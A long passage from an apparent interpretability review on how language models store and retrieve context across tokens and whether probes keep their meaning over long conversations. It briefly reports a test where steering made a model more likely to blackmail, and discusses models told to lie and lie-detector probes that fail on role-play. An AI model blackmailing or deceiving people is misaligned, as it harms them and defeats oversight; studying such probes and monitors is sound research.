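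Patching "Marie" should have a large effect under both accounts, because any copies at later positions change along with the original. To tell the accounts apart, the experimenter also has to freeze the positions in between, holding their vectors at the values from the unpatched run. The prediction then still changes if the model looks the information up at "Marie", but stays the same if it relies on copies at the later words, because the frozen copies still indicate a woman.

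Overwriting a vector has no effect on later positions if they have already read it in a lower layer. The layer at which overwriting stops working therefore shows roughly when attention fetches the information.

Ablation can be limited to certain positions in the same way. To erase one feature and leave everything else in the vector x, researchers subtract the component along the feature's direction d, which has length one:

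x′ = x − ( x · d ) d

### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used both methods to study how models judge whether a text is positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Five ways of computing it gave similar results.

In one task, Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete short film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads attend from the last token directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed". Other heads write the sentiment to the position of the neutral word "movie" in the conclusion, and later heads read it there. The researchers call this second pattern the summarization motif.

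They found more of it in Pythia-2.8B, using stories about two people. For example, John hates parties and Mark loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether John feels "nervous" or "excited". Replacing what the attention heads read from the two statements of preference, including the commas that end them, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the two commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed so that the heads couldn't stop attending to the commas.

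The effect of patching the full stops, relative to patching the phrases before them, grew with the distance to the final question. The ratio was 0.29 when the question followed soon after, and 1.15 when 22 irrelevant tokens came after each phrase.

Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews, keeping only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Erasing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. If guessing gets half the reviews right, erasing the direction everywhere removed 76% of the accuracy above chance, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%.

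This is good evidence for the retrieval account, in which the model stores a summary at a few positions and reads it later, although the summary is not stored where the information first appeared. It also fits the finding that slow latents activate disproportionately often at punctuation. But it doesn't rule out a standing representation. Tigges and colleagues did not erase the direction at ordinary neutral words alone. If erasing it at "the" and "of" had also caused an 18-point drop, commas would be only some of the many places that hold the sentiment. Patching a full stop also changes anything that later tokens copy from it, so the growing effect of patching full stops doesn't show that the last token reads them directly.

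### Punctuation in other models

A later study, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set vectors to zero in one layer at a time. Punctuation counted as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed when the vectors for the full stops and question mark were zeroed, and as sufficient if accuracy survived when only those vectors were kept. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of the Gemma model's.

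The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for summaries than it looks. In the model's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient, but it is also the last token of the prompt, where the model presumably has to assemble its answer anyway. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

Swapping vectors gives a cleaner test. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a text that began "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek's answer matched the swapped-in text about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20% of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was almost absent in Gemma. In some models, a full stop can therefore hold the content of its sentence for a short stretch of layers. The comparison between models is uncertain because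 the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small adjustments to the other two.

### Reconstructing earlier text from function words

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, approached the question by asking how much of the preceding text one token's vectors contain. They combined the vectors at token i from all layers into a single vector e_i and trained a copy of the language model to reproduce the earlier words from it. The score is:

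C_i = −log P( w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i )

A low score means the earlier text is easy to reconstruct. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, scores were lowest for determiners (words like "the") and punctuation, and among the highest for nouns.

This pattern could come from a standing representation or from a model that collects context only for hard predictions. Words like "the" are everywhere and reveal nothing about the subject themselves, so finding context there suggests a standing representation. But the model also especially needs context at "the", because almost any noun could follow. After a noun, the next token is often easy to predict, such as "of" or a comma.

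Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether models rely on these tokens by deleting them from the text. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU and on BABILong, a test that scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
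| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

They take the losses as a sign that models store context at these tokens, but the study doesn't favor that explanation over a simpler one. Deleting the tokens changed the input text rather than the internal vectors, so the model also lost grammatical information and had to read a kind of text it had rarely seen in training. Asking GPT-4o to preserve the meaning helps with the lost information but not with the unfamiliar text. Patching the vectors at "the" while leaving the word in place would be a better test.

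### Binding names to attributes

Besides the sentiment of a passage, a model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom when the text describes several people. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, asking it for one person's city.

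They propose that the model attaches a matching tag, a binding ID, to each person and country that belong together. With k for the number of the pair, the vectors are approximately:

person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the person e, f_A(a) represents the country a, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the two halves of the tag. When asked about Alice, the model looks up the country whose tag matches hers.

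Feng and Steinhardt replaced all the vectors at "France" with those from the same place in another text, which named a different country. They kept the vectors in the rest of the text unchanged, so any copies of "Alice lives in France" at later words still had the old content. When asked about Alice, the model gave the answer for the new country, so it did not rely on any such copies.

To test the tags themselves, the researchers estimated the difference between the tags of the two pairs by averaging over many texts, then added this difference to one country's vectors and subtracted it from the other's. As expected, the model then mixed up the two people. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. When they swapped both the countries' and the people's tags, so that the tags matched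 again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length did not lower accuracy.

The tags seem fairly general. Tag differences taken from a task about coloured shapes still gave 71% accuracy on texts with three people and three countries, where chance is 33%. The mechanism appeared in every large enough Pythia and LLaMA model, but Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model binds differently.

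These results are some of the strongest evidence that models look up context when they need it. They show that, at least in this task, the model doesn't depend on copies elsewhere in the text, though unused copies could still exist.

### One story, from storing to fetching

Feng and Steinhardt studied how the model stores the pairs but not how it finds the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about what two characters believe. A simplified version reads:

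> Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

The model answers in three stages.

1. **Store.** The model marks each item by its order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2, the cup is object 2, and coffee is drink 2. At the token "coffee", it collects the marks "character 2" and "object 2" and keeps them next to "drink 2".
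2. **Point.** The names in the question get the same marks as in the story. Attention copies "character 2" and "object 2" to the last token of the prompt, a colon after which the answer begins.
3. **Fetch.** From the colon, attention finds the earlier position with matching marks and brings back "drink 2". It then uses "drink 2" to find the word "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call such a lookup a lookback. The copy of the marks at the colon is the pointer, the copy at "coffee" is the address, and the information that attention retrieves is the payload. Answering the question takes two lookbacks, one to retrieve the mark "drink 2" and one to retrieve the word.

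The evidence comes from patching. The researchers ran the model on a second story, which reverses the order of the characters and objects and has different drinks, so that Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the model's vector at the colon into the original run. Above layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which is not the correct answer in either story. The copied vector must have contained something like "drink 1", which the model then looked up in the original story.

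Similar experiments located the other parts of the process.

| What the patch replaced | Layers where the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story, with the drinks frozen | 20 to 34 |
| Both drinks, using a story with the two sentences reversed | 33 to 38 |
| The colon, changing the answer to the drink in the same place in the order | 34 to 52 |
| The colon, changing the answer to the other story's drink | above 56 |

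The patch at the colon is strong evidence against a standing representation of the drinks. It replaces the whole vector, so it would have transferred the word "tea" in whatever form the model stored it. Until shortly before layer 56, the colon held no copy of the word that the model could use. But the model does prepare for the question by collecting the marks at "coffee" before it is clear whether anyone will ask about the cup. Prakash and colleagues suggest this is useful because a model can't predict what it will have to answer later.

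Another experiment used stories that say whether one character can see what the other does. If Carla saw Bob fill the bottle, she should know about the beer, and otherwise the model should answer "unknown". Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both places were patched together. A lookup by matching marks predicts this result, because replacing only the pointer or only the address breaks the match.

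All these stories follow a template, and the researchers tested only stories whose questions the model answered correctly. The results show how a successful lookup works, but they don't measure how often the model uses one in ordinary text.

### When the list gets longer

Looking up an answer by order of appearance works well for two characters but less well for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found this by patching the last token between lists designed so that each possible lookup method would produce a different word.

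In a short example, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The other text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. After the patch, the original run could give four answers:

- "Jam", if the copied vector means "the second pair in the list". This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale", if it means "whatever goes with Ann". This is the lexical mechanism.
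- "Pie", if it points directly to the word "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea", if the patch has no effect.

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism dominated for groups near the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the indicated one. Feng and Steinhardt had found that their model confused pairs whose tags were too similar, which may be related. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more exact and partly compensate for this imprecision.

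The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to "Tim" to answer the question "Who loves tea?" The model needs this because "Tim" comes before "tea" and information can't flow backwards, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea". Such a pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, so the researchers patched from a text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. Patching just before the layer where retrieval starts didn't make the model answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had no "cod" to refer to in the original text. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

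Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms into one score for each group i in the list:

Y_i = w_pos · N( i; i_P, σ² ) + w_lex · [ i = i_L ] + w_ref · [ i = i_R ]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that the positional mechanism indicates. Its width σ depends on i_P and is larger in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the group indicated by the lexical or reflexive mechanism and 0 for all others, and the weights on these two terms also vary with the place in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting probabilities scored 0.95 against those of Gemma 2 2B. Using position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. These figures describe averages over many patches, so they are less informative about any single answer.

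The pattern of mechanisms was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more blurred. They suggest this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

If every position held the pairs in usable form, it is hard to see why the answer would depend so much on where a pair stood in the list. The results therefore support retrieval on demand, and they also show that retrieval can fail. But this kind of task favors retrieval most, because the question concerns only one of the 20 pairs.

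### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A character's mood is a better test case, because it can last for a whole conversation but matter only to some of the words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents it. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For every emotion, they averaged the model's vectors over these stories from the 50th token on and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which the vectors varied in emotionally neutral text. The researchers stress that the resulting emotion vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

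They conclude that the vectors track the operative emotion, the one relevant to processing the current text and predicting what comes next. They write that the vectors "do not by themselves persistently track the emotional state of any particular entity", including the Assistant, the character that Claude plays. They add that the model can still track a character's emotions by attending back to earlier positions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors follow the fictional character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's at the end.

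The researchers compared emotion readings at the end of a user's message and at the colon just before the Assistant's reply, using prompts where the two should differ in emotion. The readings at the two positions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The reading at the colon also better predicted the emotion in the reply that followed, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the end of the user's message.

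They also wrote 16 passages, each about two people with different emotions who are both mentioned again later. When a word such as "her" referred back to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model seems to look up the emotion when it is needed, much as Pythia retrieves John's feelings about parties when his name comes up again.

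Another test kept the words fixed, as Chien and colleagues did with sentences from *Anna Karenina*. A user says their marriage has been really "hard" or really "good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" vector differed slightly between the two versions for most of the shared description, and strongly at the colon before the reply. The small difference is evidence for a weak standing representation, because only the earlier word can have caused it. The large difference at the colon suggests that the model gathers the information again when it has to reply.

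### The search for a lasting emotional state

The researchers also trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state, because the way they made the emotion vectors might have caused them to miss one. They trained it on dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but may hide it or talk about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so chance was 6.7%. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the conversation was on a neutral topic.

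Despite those figures, the probe may have learned quirks of the training dialogues rather than an emotion that is present even where the text doesn't express it. On ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if a lasting state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or leaves it implicit in what attention can retrieve from earlier positions. This failed search is weaker evidence than a patch of the whole vector, because a patch works however the model represents the information.

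The researchers used dialogues between a user and an Assistant with independently chosen emotions, and computed separate vectors for each participant's emotion during the user's turns and during the Assistant's turns. The user's emotion during the user's turns had nearly the same direction as the Assistant's emotion during the Assistant's turns. The emotion of whoever was not speaking had a different direction, which was also shared between the two roles. The pattern held when they replaced the roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model has directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion, but none that clearly belong to Claude.

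Someone who tracks the Assistant's emotion along a single direction will therefore see it disappear whenever the user speaks, although the model may represent it along the other direction. That is closer to a standing representation than the claim about operative emotions suggests. However, the researchers averaged over whole turns, so the other speaker's emotion may not be present at every token. They also note that these directions partly reflect how the current speaker might react, which is relevant to predicting that speaker's words.

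All of this evidence comes from reading vectors without changing them. Most of the study's interventions tested whether emotion vectors influence behaviour at all. For example, steering with the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. But the researchers steered throughout the scenario, so the result doesn't show which token positions matter.

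In a more selective experiment, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion vector only at the tokens that described certain activities. Adding the "blissful" vector made the model choose those activities more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose them less often. The model made its choice at a later token, so the information added at the description must have reached that token, either directly or through the tokens in between. The retrieval account requires this, but a standing representation could produce the same effect. A sharper test would erase a person's emotion from all the tokens between the first mention and the word "her". If the emotion vector still became active at "her", the model must have looked it up at the first mention.

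## Whether a feature keeps its meaning over a long conversation

Anyone who follows a direction through a long text assumes that it stands for the same property at token 10,000 as at token 10. Training favours this consistency, but the meaning of Gemma's context-binding latents seems to vary from text to text, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it by fitting directions on short prompts and reading them again after whole conversations.

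### Fitting a direction for factuality

They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 and used yes/no questions. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one to make the opposite answer correct, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

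The researchers added each question to the end of a prompt, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's vector at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't give. They then trained a logistic regression on generic questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and its weights define the factuality direction. With φ for the regression's score, a⁺ for the correct answer to question q and a⁻ for the incorrect one, they summarise the result as:

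margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ], over all questions q

If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores later become −3 and −1, it adds −2, because the incorrect answer now scores as more factual than the correct one. If both scores instead drop by 3, to −1 and −5, the question still adds 4, so an equal shift in both scores leaves the margin unchanged.

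In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues used a three-turn exchange in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model then answers two questions falsely. After this exchange, the margin was negative for generic questions that had not been used to fit the regression. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way on ethical questions, also reversed. The model's answers reversed too, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%.

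The most likely explanation is that this direction always represented something other than factuality, perhaps the answer the model is expected to give. In an ordinary chat, that answer is also the correct one. For the remaining experiments, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and still labelled the true answers as factual. The regression then had to find a direction that works whether or not the model is answering truthfully.

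### Conversations that reverse the margin

This more robust direction also reversed, but only for some questions. Lampinen and colleagues used a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious, and another in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had.

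In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
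| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, "correct" means the answer the researchers counted as factual, such as denying that the model has qualia. People might dispute that, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

The generic questions are the most informative part of this result because, at the same point in the same conversation, the direction still separates correct from incorrect answers about sound in space. Neither the length of the conversation nor a wholesale change in what the direction stands for can therefore explain the reversal. What changes depends on the content of the conversation. Nothing in a conversation about chakras bears on acoustics, but the model's earlier claim to be a god does bear on questions about its identity, and its answers to those questions did get worse.

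In a further experiment, Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, and the margin reversed much as it had with the replayed text. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

The researchers also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. This reversed much of the drop in the margin for chakra questions, but the margin did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

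Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it hardly changed. A story about a language model gaining consciousness had somewhat more effect.

### Layers, model sizes and steering

The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way up the model, and persisted through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may be worse at using context. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day. That model was unsuitable for the consciousness test because, even without the conversation, it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly, about as well as guessing.

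Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search. Without using labelled answers, this method looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions. It was less reliable than the regression, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

For steering, they needed a different direction, because changing the vector at the answer token comes too late to affect the answer. They fitted one at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was yes. Adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes to chakra questions without a conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, steering had about the same effect with and without the conversation.

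The direction may have kept its meaning even though its effect reversed. On opposite day, a stronger signal that the correct answer is yes should make the model say no. The chakras conversation may have had a similar effect, since the model got every question about chakras wrong. If so, the direction would still stand for the correct answer and only its influence on the output would have changed, but the experiment doesn't test this.

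These results also don't show that the model holds a reversed judgement throughout the conversation. The researchers took every reading at an answer token they had added at the end, so the model could have used attention to retrieve what it needed from earlier turns only at that point. The rapid swings in the scripted argument also resemble what Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions, where directions represent the emotions of whoever is speaking at the moment.

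### Words arranged in a grid

Other experiments give words a new structure that exists only in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (*ICLR*), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only a random walk between neighbouring words. *Priors in Time* uses the same idea with a smaller grid.

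To see how the model represents each word, Park and colleagues averaged its vectors over the word's recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the averages along the first two. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this without a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy:

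E = Σ A_ij ‖ h_i − h_j ‖², over all pairs of words i and j

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the vectors for neighbouring words become more alike. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly.

The model needs more context for larger grids. In a later reproduction with a 16-word grid, it put about 90% of its probability on valid next words after roughly 1,000 tokens. A feature can therefore look stable over the first hundred tokens of a prompt and still be part of a quite different arrangement later.

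However, the old meanings remain in some layers and directions. In an experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as in ordinary usage, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26. Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two components still showed the ordinary order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled one. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. Here the model seems to have added new information along other directions while the old directions kept their meaning.

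It is less clear whether the model uses the grid. When Park and colleagues changed the last word's coordinates along the first two components to those of another word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They describe the grid's causal role as real but incomplete.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads can find the word that followed "apple" last time, with help from previous-token heads, which copy information from the previous token. In a random walk, that word is always a valid next word, so the model can do the task without representing a grid. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads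 lowered accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Switching off 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85.

The grid could then be a by-product of averaging. If every vector for "apple" also contains a trace of the word before it, the average for "apple" contains traces of all its neighbours. Arditi showed that this is enough to produce a grid by starting with 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours:

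ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j, over all neighbours j of word i

In this account, no direction changes its meaning. One part of the vector still stands for "apple" and another for the previous word, and only their average looks like a new concept. The account doesn't fully explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning. Changing the coordinates may partly change which word the induction heads look up, so the account conflicts less with the coordinate experiment than it may seem to.

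*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found grids and lines of this kind in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, but the models had trouble using them. They continued a walk well when it was in their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens before the answer, although the grid was just as clear in their vectors. In another test, the models had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down" from examples that followed the walk. The best results were around 40% on a four-by-four grid, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

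The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in those examples than in the walk. The rearrangement is therefore partly confined to positions within the walk, and the same word can have a different representation shortly afterwards.

### An estimate that moves along a curve

A probe can also fail because the content has moved outside the range the probe was trained on. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. After 1,000 numbers, the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700. The mean of the model's predictions adapted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value.

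The vectors for different means lie along a curve. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked on nearby pairs but got worse on pairs further away. Anyone who applied that probe late in the list might conclude the feature had changed its meaning, when the estimate had only moved along the curve. Steering the vectors in a straight line from 300 towards 700 produced predictions with a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

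The researchers took their readings at commas, where the model has to predict the next number, so the experiment can't show whether the estimate is also present at tokens where the model doesn't need it.

### A changed meaning, a changed judgement or a role

The factuality margin may reverse because the direction has come to mean something else. Or the direction may still represent what the model treats as true, while the model now judges the content differently. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model is playing a role, and that its representations fit what the character would say.

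There is good evidence that models' answers change as context accumulates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4's changed in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts. The models' choices of action also changed, though not always to the same extent. In longer conversations with a persuasive partner, stated positions tended to change early, while actions kept changing. But the study measured only outputs, which could be the same whether a model had changed its judgement or adopted a new role.

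The generic questions are evidence against the direction having changed its meaning altogether. Its meaning could still have changed for one topic only, which is hard to distinguish from a changed judgement. One test is to train a new probe late in the conversation and see whether it can recover the original answers. Topic questions alone can't settle this, because a new probe can be perfectly accurate on a fully reversed set by using the old direction with the opposite sign.

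The training data also has to include generic questions, which haven't reversed. If one direction then classifies both kinds correctly, including questions on topics it wasn't trained on, the model still represents the correct answers and the original probe was partly reading something else. If researchers can't find such a direction, it's more likely that the model's judgement changed, though the model could still represent the answers in a form that a linear probe misses. For probes of truth under instructions to deceive, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly recommends testing one fixed direction in every condition alongside newly fitted ones, and warns that a below-chance result alone doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

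Some recent results suggest that a model can represent what is true separately from the role it is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that earlier probes fail on falsehoods told in role-play, but it presents a new probe that separates true from false statements there. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction separating falsehoods believed in a past era from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth. A model could therefore represent that a character would accept a claim without representing the claim as true.

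Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted separate directions for honest and dishonest answers at each layer. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to lie, the direction from false to true statements at first matched the one in the honest condition, began to turn in the middle layers, and pointed almost the opposite way by the later layers. They found the same pattern when they told the model to agree with a user's mistakes, and for left and right when it had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint. Copying the outputs of a few attention heads from the lying condition into an honest run changed both the answers and the rotation. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two share a cause, but they don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

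This suggests that a model told to lie first represents the correct answer and then transforms it. Lampinen and colleagues did not find this early stage, since the margin was already reversed in the first layers where factuality was readable. The results may differ because lying on instruction is different from being drawn into a role, or because the two studies used different models and fitted their directions differently.

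The role-playing account best fits the weak effect of the stories and the scripted argument, where the margin changed with the speaker. The account also fits the replayed conversations, where it made little difference whether Gemma had written its own replies. But the margin might swing in the same way during an argument if the model revised its judgement after every message. A sharper test would keep the wording of the claims about chakras and change only their source, for example by placing them in the model's earlier replies or in a document the user quotes. If the margin reverses only when the claims appear as the model's own, the role matters more than the content. The weak effect of the stories is some evidence for this, but the stories contained different claims from the conversations.

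### Using a probe fitted on short texts

Checking a probe fitted on short texts against a few known facts late in a conversation may not be enough. In the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed this check despite being wrong about chakras. The check has to include questions about the conversation's topic whose answers the researcher knows independently of the model. It should also cover several conversations, because steering kept its usual effect in one of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations and had the opposite effect in the other.

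The probe's training data matter as much as the check. In a short, honest exchange, the true answer is usually also the answer the model will give, the most likely continuation, and the one that best fits the preceding text. A probe trained on such exchanges can learn any of these properties and appear to detect truth. Adding texts in which the properties differ helps rule out some of these explanations, although the opposite-day examples show that one such setting isn't enough.

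It also helps to check whether the scores have shifted or their order has reversed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a probe trained on plain statements to statements in chat format. The probe still separated true from false almost as well as one trained on chat format, and only the typical level of the scores had changed. A new threshold corrects that shift, but it can't help when false answers score higher than true ones. Both problems occurred in the consciousness conversation, where the scores for all answers fell and the correct answers ended up below the incorrect ones.

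The same caution applies to naming the latents of an SAE. Luo and colleagues trained their persistent SAEs on 256-token sequences, and examples from those sequences can't show what a latent responds to after thousands of tokens. The statistics of a model's vectors also change along a text, so a probe reused at a distant position, as in their prompt-injection test, will probably lose some accuracy even if the feature keeps its meaning.

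Training on long texts is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an error rate of 2.38% for a probe trained on long inputs, at 22 times the cost of training on short ones. A probe with a different design, trained only on short inputs, had an error rate of 2.53%. Better designs can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of training on short inputs, but a probe cannot learn when a conversation reverses the order of its scores unless its training data includes such conversations.
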